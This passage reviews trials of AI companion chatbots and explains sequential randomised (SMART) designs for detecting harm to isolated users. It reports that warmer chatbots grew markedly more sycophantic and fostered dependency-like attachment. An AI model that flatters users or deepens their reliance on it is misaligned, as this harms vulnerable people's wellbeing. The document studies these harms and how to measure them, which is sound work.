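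### Memory and warmth over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised whether a chatbot remembered earlier conversations, along with two other factors. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, to chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. For half the participants, GPT-4o summarised each conversation, and from the second day the chatbot's prompt included the summaries and an instruction to use them. For the others, the chatbot started afresh every time. The other two randomised factors were whether a person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and how far the chatbot tried to build a relationship, on a five-step scale from cold and formal to very warm.

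The researchers set the warmth of the model (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B) with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model more formal. They preferred this to a written instruction because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the style scores of models given written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while those of strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

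The trial randomised each of the three features separately, so all three comparisons use the same participants. Of the 1,996 participants who had at least one conversation, 999 had a chatbot with memory and 997 had one without.

Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health after four weeks. People with the memory version saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3 points out of 100), and saw AI in general as slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points). Participants did notice the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave it 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without.

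Warmth mattered more. Compared with the two colder versions, the two warmer ones raised ratings of engagingness by 7.4 points, sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points, and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations). The interval rules out a large average effect but not serious harm to a few users. If one user in twenty had lost half a standard deviation and nobody else had changed, the average effect would have been −0.025, well inside the interval.

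The memory result does not show that memory is harmless, for two reasons. First, the trial fixed the length and number of conversations and paid people to take part, so it could not show any harm that memory causes by drawing people into longer and more frequent use. Second, the statistical model allowed the effect of memory to vary with the chatbot's warmth but not with the topic, so any effect confined to personal conversations would be averaged with the policy debates and appear at about half its true size.

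The interpretation of the result for topics depends on the comparison group. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Either the personal conversations did harm or the policy ones did some good. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people from a second study who had talked to the AI only once. The personal-topics group looked no different from these people, and the policy group looked better. This suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this evidence is weaker than the rest of the trial.

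### People who want the AI more and like it less

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four profiles by whether their "liking" and "wanting" rose or fell over the month. They estimated each person's liking slope from ratings after every conversation, and the wanting slope from the weekly question about feeling sad that the conversations were over.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
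| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

According to the paper, the 23.0% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less showed signals of dependency formation. This figure alone is weak evidence, because each profile would hold about a quarter of the participants even if both slopes were pure noise around zero. Each person's wanting slope is also based on at most four ratings, and a slope barely above zero counts the same as a steep one.

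Wanting rose for 68% of people, mostly because it jumped in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Liking fell for 41%. If the two changes were independent, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would fit the dependency profile, in which wanting rises and liking falls. The observed share was lower, at 23%, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

Comparing the randomised groups gives much better evidence, because noise in the slopes affects every group alike. The dependency profile was more common with warmer chatbots than with colder ones, with one extra case for every 23 people given a warmer version (a number needed to harm of 23). The number needed to harm was also 23 for personal topics compared with political ones, and 11 for a warm chatbot discussing personal topics compared with a cold one discussing politics. The reported odds ratios imply that roughly 25% of people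 given warmer chatbots had the profile, compared with 21% of those given colder ones. In the last comparison, the shares were roughly 27% and 18%.

The first of these figures is uncertain. The test was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 8.5 percentage points, so the true number needed to harm could be 12 or many hundreds. The combined figure has stronger statistical support (p = 0.002).

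It is also unclear how much harm the "dependency" profile represents. People rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging on the first day, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Someone whose rating of a warm chatbot slipped from 75 to 72 would be counted as liking it less over time, even though they still liked it more than someone whose rating of a cold chatbot rose from 60 to 62. Some of the extra "dependency" in the warm groups may therefore be novelty wearing off. The wellbeing scales showed no matching decline.

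Few companies would sell the cold, formal version, so a company would also want a comparison that starts from its current product. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the trial's scale, where 0 is the unsteered model and 1 is the warmest. Most measures of attachment peaked at around 0.5, so making a current product a little warmer could have an effect that differs in size, and even in direction, from that of making it as warm as possible. Kirk and colleagues did not report a test of whether memory made the dependency profile more common, which would be the test most relevant to adaptation.

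### Two kinds of personalisation over five days

Akbulut and colleagues made personalisation their main question. Their participants talked to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on assigned topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. One group used an assistant with a growing memory, another used one with a fixed persona from the intake questionnaire, and a control group used one with neither. The analysis covered 992 people who finished all five days. About 10% of those who completed the first session later dropped out, at similar rates in the three groups.

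Most of the planned comparisons found no effect. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the assistant, accept more impossible suggestions from it, report more intimate conversations, feel more comfortable asking it for advice, or regret more of what they had shared. Closeness grew over the week, but it also grew in the control group. Without that group, an evaluator might well have attributed the increase to memory.

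These null results are less precise than those from the four-week trial. The team wanted 380 people per group, for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended with about 330. The average closeness rating was about 4.2 points, and the 95% interval for the memory group's difference from control runs from roughly −0.23 to +0.28 points, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

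The groups did differ in how many pieces of personal information participants included in their messages. The count rose by 0.156 per session in the control group and by 0.096 more than that in the memory group, which is about 60% faster (p = 0.011). Participants with memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may have been telling the assistant more without noticing. The researchers had not planned this analysis of growth rates in advance and did not correct it for the number of outcomes examined. The difference in average counts, 3.34 against 3.04, narrowly missed significance after correction. The effect on disclosure deserves a proper test because each extra disclosure gives a system with memory more to adapt to.

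The most useful result for anyone designing such a trial came on the first day, when people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the assistant's advice than people in the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent an assistant that seems to know them before they have built up any rapport. That could explain the questionnaire group's reaction but not the memory group's, because the memory group's assistant had no memories yet. A likelier cause, given in a footnote, is that the groups' system prompts differed.

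The published prompts differ in several ways. The personalised prompt told the model that it was a personalised assistant and that very few of its replies should be generic. It also told the model to match the user's emotional intensity without escalating it. The published control prompt lacks this instruction, although the paper describes adding one like it for every group. Any of these differences might have made the advice less persuasive. The gap did not clearly narrow in the memory group over the week, so a comparison on day five would still have mixed the effects of memory and prompt wording.

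Evaluators can fix this by giving every group the same prompt and leaving the memory section empty for the control group. They can easily check that this has worked by measuring an outcome before any memories exist. If the groups already differ at that point, evaluators can compare how much each group changes from the first session onwards, as the analysis of disclosures did. Even this comparison is imperfect, because an instruction to tailor replies may have more effect once there are memories to draw on.

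The two kinds of personalisation also had different effects. After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group did not show the same drop for friends and experts, though only the difference for experts was statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that an assistant working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. If so, a trial of one kind of personalisation is weak evidence about the other.

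### When people choose how much to chat

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have a particular kind of conversation. None of these conditions had a significant effect on psychosocial outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

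The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so the second finding is observational and does not establish that heavy use caused harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatting has no effect on anyone. One person in ten is isolated and scores 60 on a loneliness scale, while everyone else scores 40. If 70% of isolated people become heavy users but only 20% of the others do, isolated people make up 28% of heavy users and 4% of light ones. Heavy users will then average 45.6 and light users 40.8. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes this gap, but not one caused by later events, such as a break-up in week two that makes someone both lonelier and more eager to talk.

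A much larger French trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), randomly assigned half its participants to be asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Among those asked to have the conversations, loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a news report on the trial, gives the number of participants as 12,365 and says people found the conversations pleasant.

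This is good evidence that daily personal conversations with current AI tools, or at least being asked to have them, make an average adult slightly worse off. "Slightly" is a guess based on the size of the trial. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) gives an expected final sample of 8,000 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be very small.

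The French result does not contradict the null results of Fang and colleagues. The choice between text and voice may have little effect even if talking to a chatbot, instead of doing something else, has a larger one. The French trial cannot show whether adaptation contributed, because people chose their own tools and the researchers did not see the conversations. It also cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on one's problems every day. The plan lists rumination as one possible mechanism, and writing a diary might also cause rumination.

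A trial with a journal group can address this. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment at the University of British Columbia with 296 first-semester students. Each day, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Many of the students presumably needed friends, so the result may not apply to French adults in general.

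### Evidence on isolated users

In the companion example, isolated people are most at risk, and most of the direct evidence about them is observational. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated their chats. More intense use at first appeared to be associated with higher wellbeing. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it was associated with lower wellbeing, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the app.

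The survey cannot show which came first. A longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence for both directions. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, and people who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more. But chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on the broader measure of connection, and the abstract describes the analyses as exploratory. Even if one clearly came before the other, there could be other causes. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an assistant may contribute to a user's isolation, be a response to it, or both.

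Self-selection may explain all of these observational findings, since memory and warmth had no measurable effect on wellbeing in the trials. But the trials may have missed a real effect because they studied a different kind of use. In the survey that preceded the four-week trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. The trial then gave everyone the same few minutes on weekdays, so it did not test the effect on a lonely person who talks to one character for hours every night. Kirk and colleagues caution that they studied a general population and that routes to explicit harm exist for vulnerable users.

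A trial could measure the effect of personalisation by recruiting isolated people who already use a companion app, letting them use it as much as they like, and randomising whether its memory keeps updating. Evaluators could then treat the amount of use as an outcome and compare it fairly between the two groups. Because participants would already be using the app, the trial would expose them to less new risk than it would people who had never used a companion, but they would still need close monitoring.

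### What a single randomisation can identify

A trial of this kind estimates the combined effect of everything that one group received and the other did not, which is often more than the treatment's name suggests. In the four-week trial, making the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% between the coldest and warmest settings the team tried, a somewhat wider range than participants experienced. The extra attachment to warmer chatbots might come from friendliness, flattery, or both.

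An adaptive system also combines several steps over time. Suppose the companion app's owner randomises people once, either to a version that opens warmly and deepens the relationship if use rises, or to one that opens neutrally and then holds back. A large trial that recorded which users were isolated would show that the product harms them.

A trial of the full package wouldn't show what to change. In the first app, the warm opening and the deepening are harmful only in combination, so removing the warm opening would eliminate the harm. In a hypothetical second app, deepening lowers isolated users' scores by 5 points whatever the opening, so removing the warm opening wouldn't help. The trial could give exactly the same results for both apps. Analysing the adaptive group separately doesn't distinguish them, because everyone whose use rose got both steps. The evaluator has to randomise people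 again at week four to tell the apps apart.

The other limit is size. With $n$ people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about

$$2.8\sqrt{2/n}$$

standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies this formula to trials of roughly the sizes described above, for everyone and for small groups within them.

| People per group in the trial | Everyone | A type making up 10% of users | A type making up 2% of users |
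|---|---|---|---|
| 330 (five-day trial) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 (memory in the four-week trial) | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 (French trial, as planned) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Adjusting for participants' starting scores can improve these figures, and in the four-week trial it seems to have roughly halved the uncertainty about emotional health. Even so, the five-day trial could have detected harm to 2% of users only if the harm was enormous. The overall average can't be used instead, because if 2% of users lose half a standard deviation and nobody else changes, the average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 157,000 people in each group.

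Planned subgroup analyses often use groups that are too broad to detect harm to a small minority. The French plan compares people above and below a loneliness score of 5, on a scale from 3 to 9, because 5 was the median in a pilot. If only the loneliest 5% of people suffer, they make up about a tenth of the lonelier half, and the other nine-tenths dilute the effect. Tail risk and bounds on the fraction harmed do not depend on the choice of subgroup cutoff.

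Dropout can hide the same people. In the four-week trial, 91% of those who started reached the final session, which is excellent for online research. But the missing 9% could include every member of a group making up 2% of users. Equal dropout rates for the two versions are only partly reassuring, since people may leave one because it bores them and the other because it upsets them. The evaluator should keep trying to reach people who stop using the system and pay them for completing the final survey, even if they never reopened the app.

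## Randomising again after users respond: SMART designs

An evaluator can find out which step of an adaptive system does harm by randomising people at each step. A *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, or SMART, randomises everyone at the start and then randomises some or all of them again later, depending on how they have responded. In a SMART of the companion app, the evaluator would randomly assign each user an opening on the first day. At week four, the evaluator would randomise the users who are using the app more than before, and the app would deepen the relationship with only some of them.

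The statisticians Philip Lavori and Ree Dawson proposed a design of this kind for testing clinical strategies in 2000. Susan Murphy, whose 2003 paper described treatments as lists of decision rules, developed it further in 2005. Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024), in *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, call the SMART design the gold standard for studying treatment regimes. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that a SMART differs from a trial that assigns people to fixed sequences, such as drug A then drug B whatever happens, because a SMART compares rules that respond to the patient.

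### A completed trial in Kenya

*Adaptive Strategies for Retention in Care among Persons Living with HIV* (Geng, Odeny and colleagues, 2023) reports a SMART called ADAPT-R. The trial addressed lapses in HIV care, which 20% to 30% of patients have within two years of starting treatment. The team randomised 1,809 adults in Kenya to usual education and counselling, weekly text messages, or a payment of 400 shillings (about $3) for each on-time clinic visit.

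In the first year, 18% of patients "lapsed", meaning they were 14 days late for a visit. The team randomised these patients again to standard outreach, texts plus payments, or a peer navigator (a lay health worker who helped with the patient's particular obstacles to care). The team also randomised patients who had received texts or payments and had not lapsed after a year to either continue or stop receiving them.

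These choices combine into 15 *embedded regimes*, which are regimes that some participants followed by design. One is "start with payments, switch to a navigator after a lapse, and otherwise stop the payments after a year". Six regimes start with payments, six with texts, and three with usual care, which had no stopping decision.

| Who was randomised | Outcome over the next year | Results |
|---|---|---|
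| Everyone | No lapse | Payments 79.7%, texts 71.7%, usual care 70.7% |
| People who lapsed | Returned to the clinic | Navigator 69.1%, texts plus payments 69.5%, standard outreach 55.7% |
| No lapse on payments | No lapse | Continue 83.5%, stop 60.3% |
| No lapse on texts | No lapse | Continue 67.8%, stop 72.2% |

The best regime began with payments, continued them for people who did not lapse, and gave a navigator to those who lapsed. Patients would spend an estimated 90.4% of days in care under this regime, 7.2 percentage points more than under usual care throughout.

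The result for stopping payments is the most interesting one for makers of AI companions. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, payments prevented lapses in about 10 of every 100 people in the first year. Stopping the payments caused lapses in about 29 of every 100 people who had done well on them, or roughly 23 of the original 100. Geng and colleagues suggest that stopping may have harmed people who had never needed the payments, perhaps because they had come to expect a reward. Another possible explanation is that payments had a larger effect in the second year. Over the full two years, giving payments for one year and then withdrawing them was not clearly better or worse than usual care. A company that makes its companion colder after users have become attached to it needs to know whether the change causes similar harm, and it can't find out from a trial that randomises people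 only on the first day.

### A trial of the companion app

Suppose 2,000 people join a SMART of the companion app, with 1,000 assigned to each opening. Half of each group start using the app more, and the app randomises those users again. The numbers below leave out chance variation.

| Opening | Use by week four | Next step | Users | Isolated users among them | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
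| Warm | Rose | Deepen | 250 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Warm | Rose | Hold back | 250 | 25 | 0.55 |
| Warm | Did not rise | Hold back | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Neutral | Rose | Deepen | 250 | 25 | 0.55 |
| Neutral | Rose | Hold back | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| Neutral | Did not rise | Hold back | 500 | 50 | 0 |

The regime "warm opening, then deepen if use rises" covers 750 of these people, the 250 in the first row and the 500 in the third. Their unweighted mean is 250 × 0.85 / 750 = 0.283, which is too low because people whose use rose make up half of all users but only a third of this group. The trial assigned the other 250 people whose use rose to a different second step.

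The remedy is to weight each person by one divided by the probability of the actions they were assigned. A user had a 1/2 chance of a warm opening. If their use rose, they then had a 1/2 chance of deepening, so the probability of both is 1/4 and the weight is 4. Someone whose use did not rise faced no second randomisation and has a weight of 2. The estimated value of the regime is

$$\hat V = \frac{250 \times 4 \times 0.85 + 500 \times 2 \times 0}{250 \times 4 + 500 \times 2} = \frac{850}{2000} = 0.425,$$

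which is the true value. In effect, the 250 people stand in for the 1,000 whose use would rise if everyone followed the regime, and the 500 stand in for the other 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to any two-stage SMART. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the regime's first action and $p_2(l)$ the probability of its second action for people with response $l$. Of $N$ participants, about $N\,p_1\,P(L = l \mid a_1)\,p_2(l)$ have response $l$ and receive both actions. Multiplying by the weight, $1/(p_1\,p_2(l))$, gives $N\,P(L = l \mid a_1)$, the number who would have that response if everyone followed the regime. The weighted mean therefore estimates the same quantity as the g-formula. Because the evaluator sets the probabilities, the ignorability and positivity assumptions hold.

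A plain mean would be correct only if the people the trial randomised again had the same average outcome as everyone else. Its error can also differ between regimes. In ADAPT-R, people who lapsed have a weight of 9, while those who did not have a weight of 6 if they started with texts or payments and 3 if they started with usual care. Plain means would therefore underrepresent lapsed patients most in the usual-care regimes. Since people who lapse presumably do worse, usual care would look better than it was.

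Weighting is correct on average but can be imprecise. Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Approaches for Analysis of SMARTs*, compared methods on simulated trials and on ADAPT-R. In the simulations, weights based on the planned probabilities gave estimates with two to six times the variance of weights based on the proportions that actually occurred. On the real data, none of the five planned comparisons showed a significant difference with either kind of weighting. Three did with targeted maximum likelihood, which combines the weights with predictions from patients' characteristics. Its confidence intervals were about half as wide, and in the simulations they contained the true value about as often as they should. The team had specified this method in advance, so they are unlikely to have chosen it for its results. An evaluator of an assistant should also specify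 the method in advance, and record whatever predicts the outcome, above all each user's wellbeing at the start.

### Too few isolated users

This trial is weak for safety work because only 25 isolated users reach the harmful combination of a warm opening and deepening. The natural comparison is with the 25 isolated users who also had a warm opening and a rise in use but whose relationship the app did not deepen. The true difference between the two groups is 6 points (−5 against +1). If wellbeing scores again have a standard deviation of 10 points, the trial would have only about a 56% chance of detecting that difference.

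Researchers often combine people across openings to get larger groups. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital health, gives an example in which 400 people join and half reach the second randomisation, so 100 receive each follow-up option. Combining the two openings in the companion trial would double the groups from 25 to 50. But deepening helps isolated users by 1 point after a neutral opening, so the combined effect is only −2.5 points. The chance of detecting it falls to about 24%.

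A better solution is *enrichment*, which means deliberately recruiting more people from the group at risk. If isolated people are half of the 2,000 participants, 125 of them reach the harmful combination and another 125 form the comparison group. The trial is then almost certain to detect a difference of 6 points.

By the earlier formula for the smallest detectable effect, an 80% chance of finding a difference of $\Delta$ between two paths requires each to have

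$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\Delta = 6$, this is 44. The whole trial then needs

$$N = \frac{n}{q \times p_1 \times r \times p_2}$$

people, where $q$ is the share who are isolated, $r$ is the share whose use rises, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two actions. That comes to 3,520 people with ordinary recruitment and 704 if half of them are isolated. Confirming that the opening changes the effect of deepening takes more people, because the evaluator has to compare four groups instead of two. The effect of deepening on isolated users is −6 points after a warm opening and +1 after a neutral one. Detecting this gap of 7 points takes 64 isolated users on each path, or 1,024 people in an enriched trial. This is the test that distinguishes an app in which the combination is harmful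 from one in which deepening is harmful by itself.

These figures depend on guesses made before the trial. ADAPT-R had fewer lapses than its planners expected, so fewer people reached the randomisation that followed a lapse. An evaluator should allow for $r$ to differ from the guess in the same way.

An enriched sample no longer resembles the app's users, so estimates for the whole population need a further weight, equal to each group's share of real users divided by its share of the sample. This is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for isolated people and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the others. Without this weight, the estimated value of a warm opening followed by deepening would be −0.875 instead of 0.425. Enrichment also makes the overall mean less precise, so the 2,000 participants estimate it about as precisely as 1,220 recruited ordinarily would.

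The correction also requires the evaluator to know what share of users are isolated. The value of this regime falls to zero if that share is 23%, so a poor survey could lead a company to the wrong conclusion about the average. The recruits must also be typical of isolated users. People who join through an online forum about loneliness might be much lonelier than other isolated users.

### Comparing regimes that share participants

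The 500 people who had a warm opening and no rise in use belong to two regimes, one in which the app deepens when use rises and one in which it holds back, because the app treats them the same way under both. Montoya and colleagues' analysis of ADAPT-R included 1,692 people, but the numbers following each of the 15 regimes add up to 4,915.

Ghosh and Chakraborty (2018), in *Comparison of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with An Ordinal Outcome*, distinguish "shared-path" regimes, which begin with the same treatment, from "distinct-path" regimes, which begin with different ones. The two warm-opening regimes are shared-path, and when the evaluator compares them, the users they share contribute equally to both and cancel out. The difference in value is the share of users whose use rose times the difference between the two groups of 250, or 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.55) = 0.15. Its standard error is about 0.45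 points. Treating the regimes as separate samples would overstate the standard error as 0.55.

For regimes with different openings, a rough formula for the total number of participants is

$$N = 4(1 + r)\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

A SMART needs $1 + r$ times as many people as an ordinary two-group trial because it divides them a second time. Detecting the difference of 0.425 between a warm opening followed by deepening and a neutral opening followed by holding back would require about 26,000 people. The enriched trial needs 704 to detect the harm to isolated users because that effect is much larger.

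When there are many regimes, comparing every pair raises the risk of false positives. *Bayesian Set of Best Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Sample Size Determination* (Artman, Ertefaie and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each regime with the best one, so 15 regimes need 14 comparisons rather than 105. This produces a set of regimes that could not be statistically distinguished from the best. In a trial of 2,000 companion users, all four regimes would probably be in this set. The evaluator could then choose the one with the lowest tail risk, since the trial would not have shown another to be better on average.

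The choice of summary still matters. Ghosh and Chakraborty developed a measure for outcomes such as "poor, moderate, good". It divides the chance that a random person under one regime does better than a random person under another by the chance that the first person does worse. For a warm opening followed by deepening, compared with a neutral opening followed by holding back, this is 45% divided by 5%, or 9. The measure ignores the size of each loss, so the most dangerous regime scores very well.

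### Finding the history that predicts harm

So far the evaluator has known that isolation matters. *Q-learning* is a way to search a user's history for facts that should change the system's next action. Rose, Laber and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Size Calculations for SMARTs*, define it for two stages with a pair of functions:

$$Q_2(h_2, a_2) = E[Y \mid H_2 = h_2, A_2 = a_2],$$

$$Q_1(h_1, a_1) = E\left[\max_{a_2} Q_2(H_2, a_2) \mid H_1 = h_1, A_1 = a_1\right].$$

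The analyst starts with the last decision and fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the user's history and the action. For companion app users whose use has risen, the correct predictions are the four regimes' outcomes, rearranged here by decision.

| User | Opening | If the app deepens | If the app holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Warm | −5 | +1 |
| Isolated | Neutral | +1 | 0 |
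| Other | Warm | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Other | Neutral | +0.5 | 0 |

The app should therefore deepen the relationship except with isolated users who had a warm opening. The analyst gives each user the better of their two predicted outcomes, then uses these to compare the openings on the first day. Half of users have no rise in use and score 0, so users who are not isolated average 0.75 after a warm opening and 0.25 after a neutral one. Isolated users average 0.5 after either opening. The best regime's value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725, as found earlier.

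The two openings tie for isolated users only if the app chooses the right next step. After a warm opening, mistaking an isolated user for someone else and deepening the relationship loses 6 points. After a neutral opening, deepening is right for everyone, so the same mistake loses nothing. The neutral opening is therefore safer for anyone the app already knows to be isolated, but Q-learning doesn't take such mistakes into account.

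The regression can find only the patterns its formula allows. Suppose the analyst lets the effect of deepening depend on isolation and on the opening separately, but not on the combination. The fitted model would estimate the effect on isolated users as −2.6 points after a warm opening and −2.4 after a neutral one, when the true effects are −6 and +1. An analyst who relied on these estimates would correctly avoid deepening with isolated users after a warm opening, but would also avoid it after a neutral one, when it would help them. More flexible models avoid this error but need more data.

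Taking the larger of two noisy predictions also makes the best regime look better than it is. If two options are equally good and the estimate for each has a standard error of 2 points, as it would with 25 people, the larger estimate is too high by 1.1 points on average. That is more than the value of any regime in this example. Rose and colleagues note that researchers almost always treat the search for a best regime as exploratory and leave confirming the result to another trial. They offer ways to make the first trial large enough that the regime it finds is likely to be close to the best. Safety teams will rarely have that many isolated users, so they will usually need the second trial.

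Analysts normally use Q-learning to find the best mean outcome. To look for harm instead, they can recode the outcome, for example by scoring users −1 if they lost at least 3 points and 0 otherwise. Other users' gains then can't outweigh the losses.

### Whom to randomise again, and when

In ADAPT-R, the tailoring variable was whether someone was 14 days late. A good tailoring variable is quick to measure and hard to misread. One such as "use has risen" needs a definition of use (minutes, messages or days), a starting level, a threshold and a rule for missing data. In one protocol covered by the review *Optimizing adaptive stepped-care interventions to change adults’ health behaviors*, women with missing step counts go on to the second randomisation along with those who missed their step target. For a companion app, missing data may mean that someone has quit, so it should probably be a separate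 category.

An evaluator who is unsure whether rising use is the right trigger can randomise everyone again, whatever their response, and use Q-learning to test this. Deepening might be just as harmful to isolated users whose use stayed level, and the trial described above would not reveal it. But randomising everyone at week four raises $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so comparisons between regimes with different openings need a third more people. It also exposes more isolated users to deepening.

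Timing is partly guesswork, but an evaluator can randomise it too. One of the 13 protocols in the same review varies how long people wait before their treatment is tailored. The length of follow-up matters at least as much. Somers, Winger and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral cancer pain intervention dosing*, report a SMART of training in coping with pain among 327 women with breast cancer. They found no difference between the treatment sequences five to eight weeks after the second randomisation, but did find one at the six-month assessment.

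Each extra stage makes the groups smaller. With two decisions, 25 of 200 isolated participants reach the harmful combination. If the app makes a third decision about people whose use has risen again, and half of those 25 qualify, each full path contains about six people. A third stage is worth having only if the company actually makes a third decision and the first two trials have left it in doubt.

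Some users must never be given certain options. Norwood and colleagues give each history $h$ a set of feasible options, and the trial randomises only within that set. If a user has mentioned suicidal thoughts, the companion app's only feasible option should be to hold back and offer help. That user keeps a weight of 2 because the second decision was not randomised. The trial can still estimate the value of "deepen if use has risen, unless the user has mentioned suicidal thoughts", and no company should release a version without that exception.

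Randomisation is sometimes possible even when risk is high. The protocol of *The Comprehensive Adaptive Multisite Prevention of University Student Suicide Trial* explains that someone who responds poorly to a first course of care might be randomised again among several second-line treatments. Everyone receives care, but it is uncertain which kind works best.

Isolated users of the companion app are a harder case. If simulated tests have suggested that deepening the relationship harms them, exposing 125 of them is hard to justify when 44 would probably be enough. The trial is easier to justify if the app on sale already deepens relationships with everyone, because randomising half of the isolated users to a version that holds back would reduce the number exposed. The evaluator should obtain consent to both randomisations at the start and explain what each version does.

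### People who leave during the trial

The companion app may drive away the people it harms. Suppose that after a warm opening and deepening, 60% of isolated users stop answering surveys but only 20% of the others do. The group of 250 shrinks to 10 isolated people and 180 others, and its average rises from 0.85 to 1.16. The regime's value then appears to be 0.58 instead of 0.425, because the users it harmed are more likely to be missing from the data.

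Another set of weights can correct this. Isolated people who stayed count for 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the others who stayed for 1/0.8 = 1.25, which brings the average back to 0.85. But this works only if isolated people who left had the same outcomes, on average, as those who stayed. If the worst-affected left, weighting by recorded facts can't correct for their absence, and the evaluator has to contact them.

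ADAPT-R dealt with this problem well. When staff could not reach someone who had lapsed, the team still randomised them again 28 days after the missed appointment, so the hardest people to reach remained in the comparison. Staff did not press patients to have the blood tests that measured the outcome, because doing so might itself have kept people in care. When a test was missing, a panel that did not know the patient's treatment decided whether to count the case as a failure or as missing. *Examining and classifying reasons for missing viral loads among adults*, a related study, investigated why results were missing. An evaluator of an assistant could similarly ask a panel to review interviews with people who quit, without telling the panel which version each person had used.

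### Changing the odds as results arrive

A trial can also shift its randomisation towards whatever seems to be working. Norwood and colleagues adapt a method called Thompson sampling, which assigns people to a regime more often the more likely it is to be the best. If $\rho_j$ is the estimated probability that regime $j$ is best, the chance of assigning it to the next person is

$$\frac{\rho_j^{\,c}}{\sum_v \rho_v^{\,c}},$$

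where $c$ is between 0 and 1. At $c = 0$ every regime is equally likely, and at $c = 1$ the chances match the current estimates. The trial begins with a period of fixed odds, and limits on the probabilities prevent it from abandoning a regime because of a few early results. In simulations based on real SMARTs, the method improved participants' outcomes without making the final comparisons less efficient.

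For the companion app, this method could make the trial more harmful. The regime with the best mean is a warm opening followed by deepening. If the algorithm assigned 70% of the 2,000 users to it, about 70 isolated people, instead of 25, would lose 5 points each. The evaluator would need to give the algorithm an outcome that counts losses much more heavily than gains, or adapt the odds separately for isolated users. There are so few isolated users that their separate odds would mostly follow noise at first.

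Enrolment can also be too fast for the randomisation odds to adapt. A popular app could enrol 2,000 people in a day, long before any 12-week outcomes are available to guide changes to the odds. Fixed odds, with a rule for stopping early if people are being harmed, are simpler and probably safer.

### How far the design has been applied

SMARTs are well established in health research. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* covers 80 of them, with a median of 360 participants among those completed. More than nine in ten randomised people in exactly two phases.

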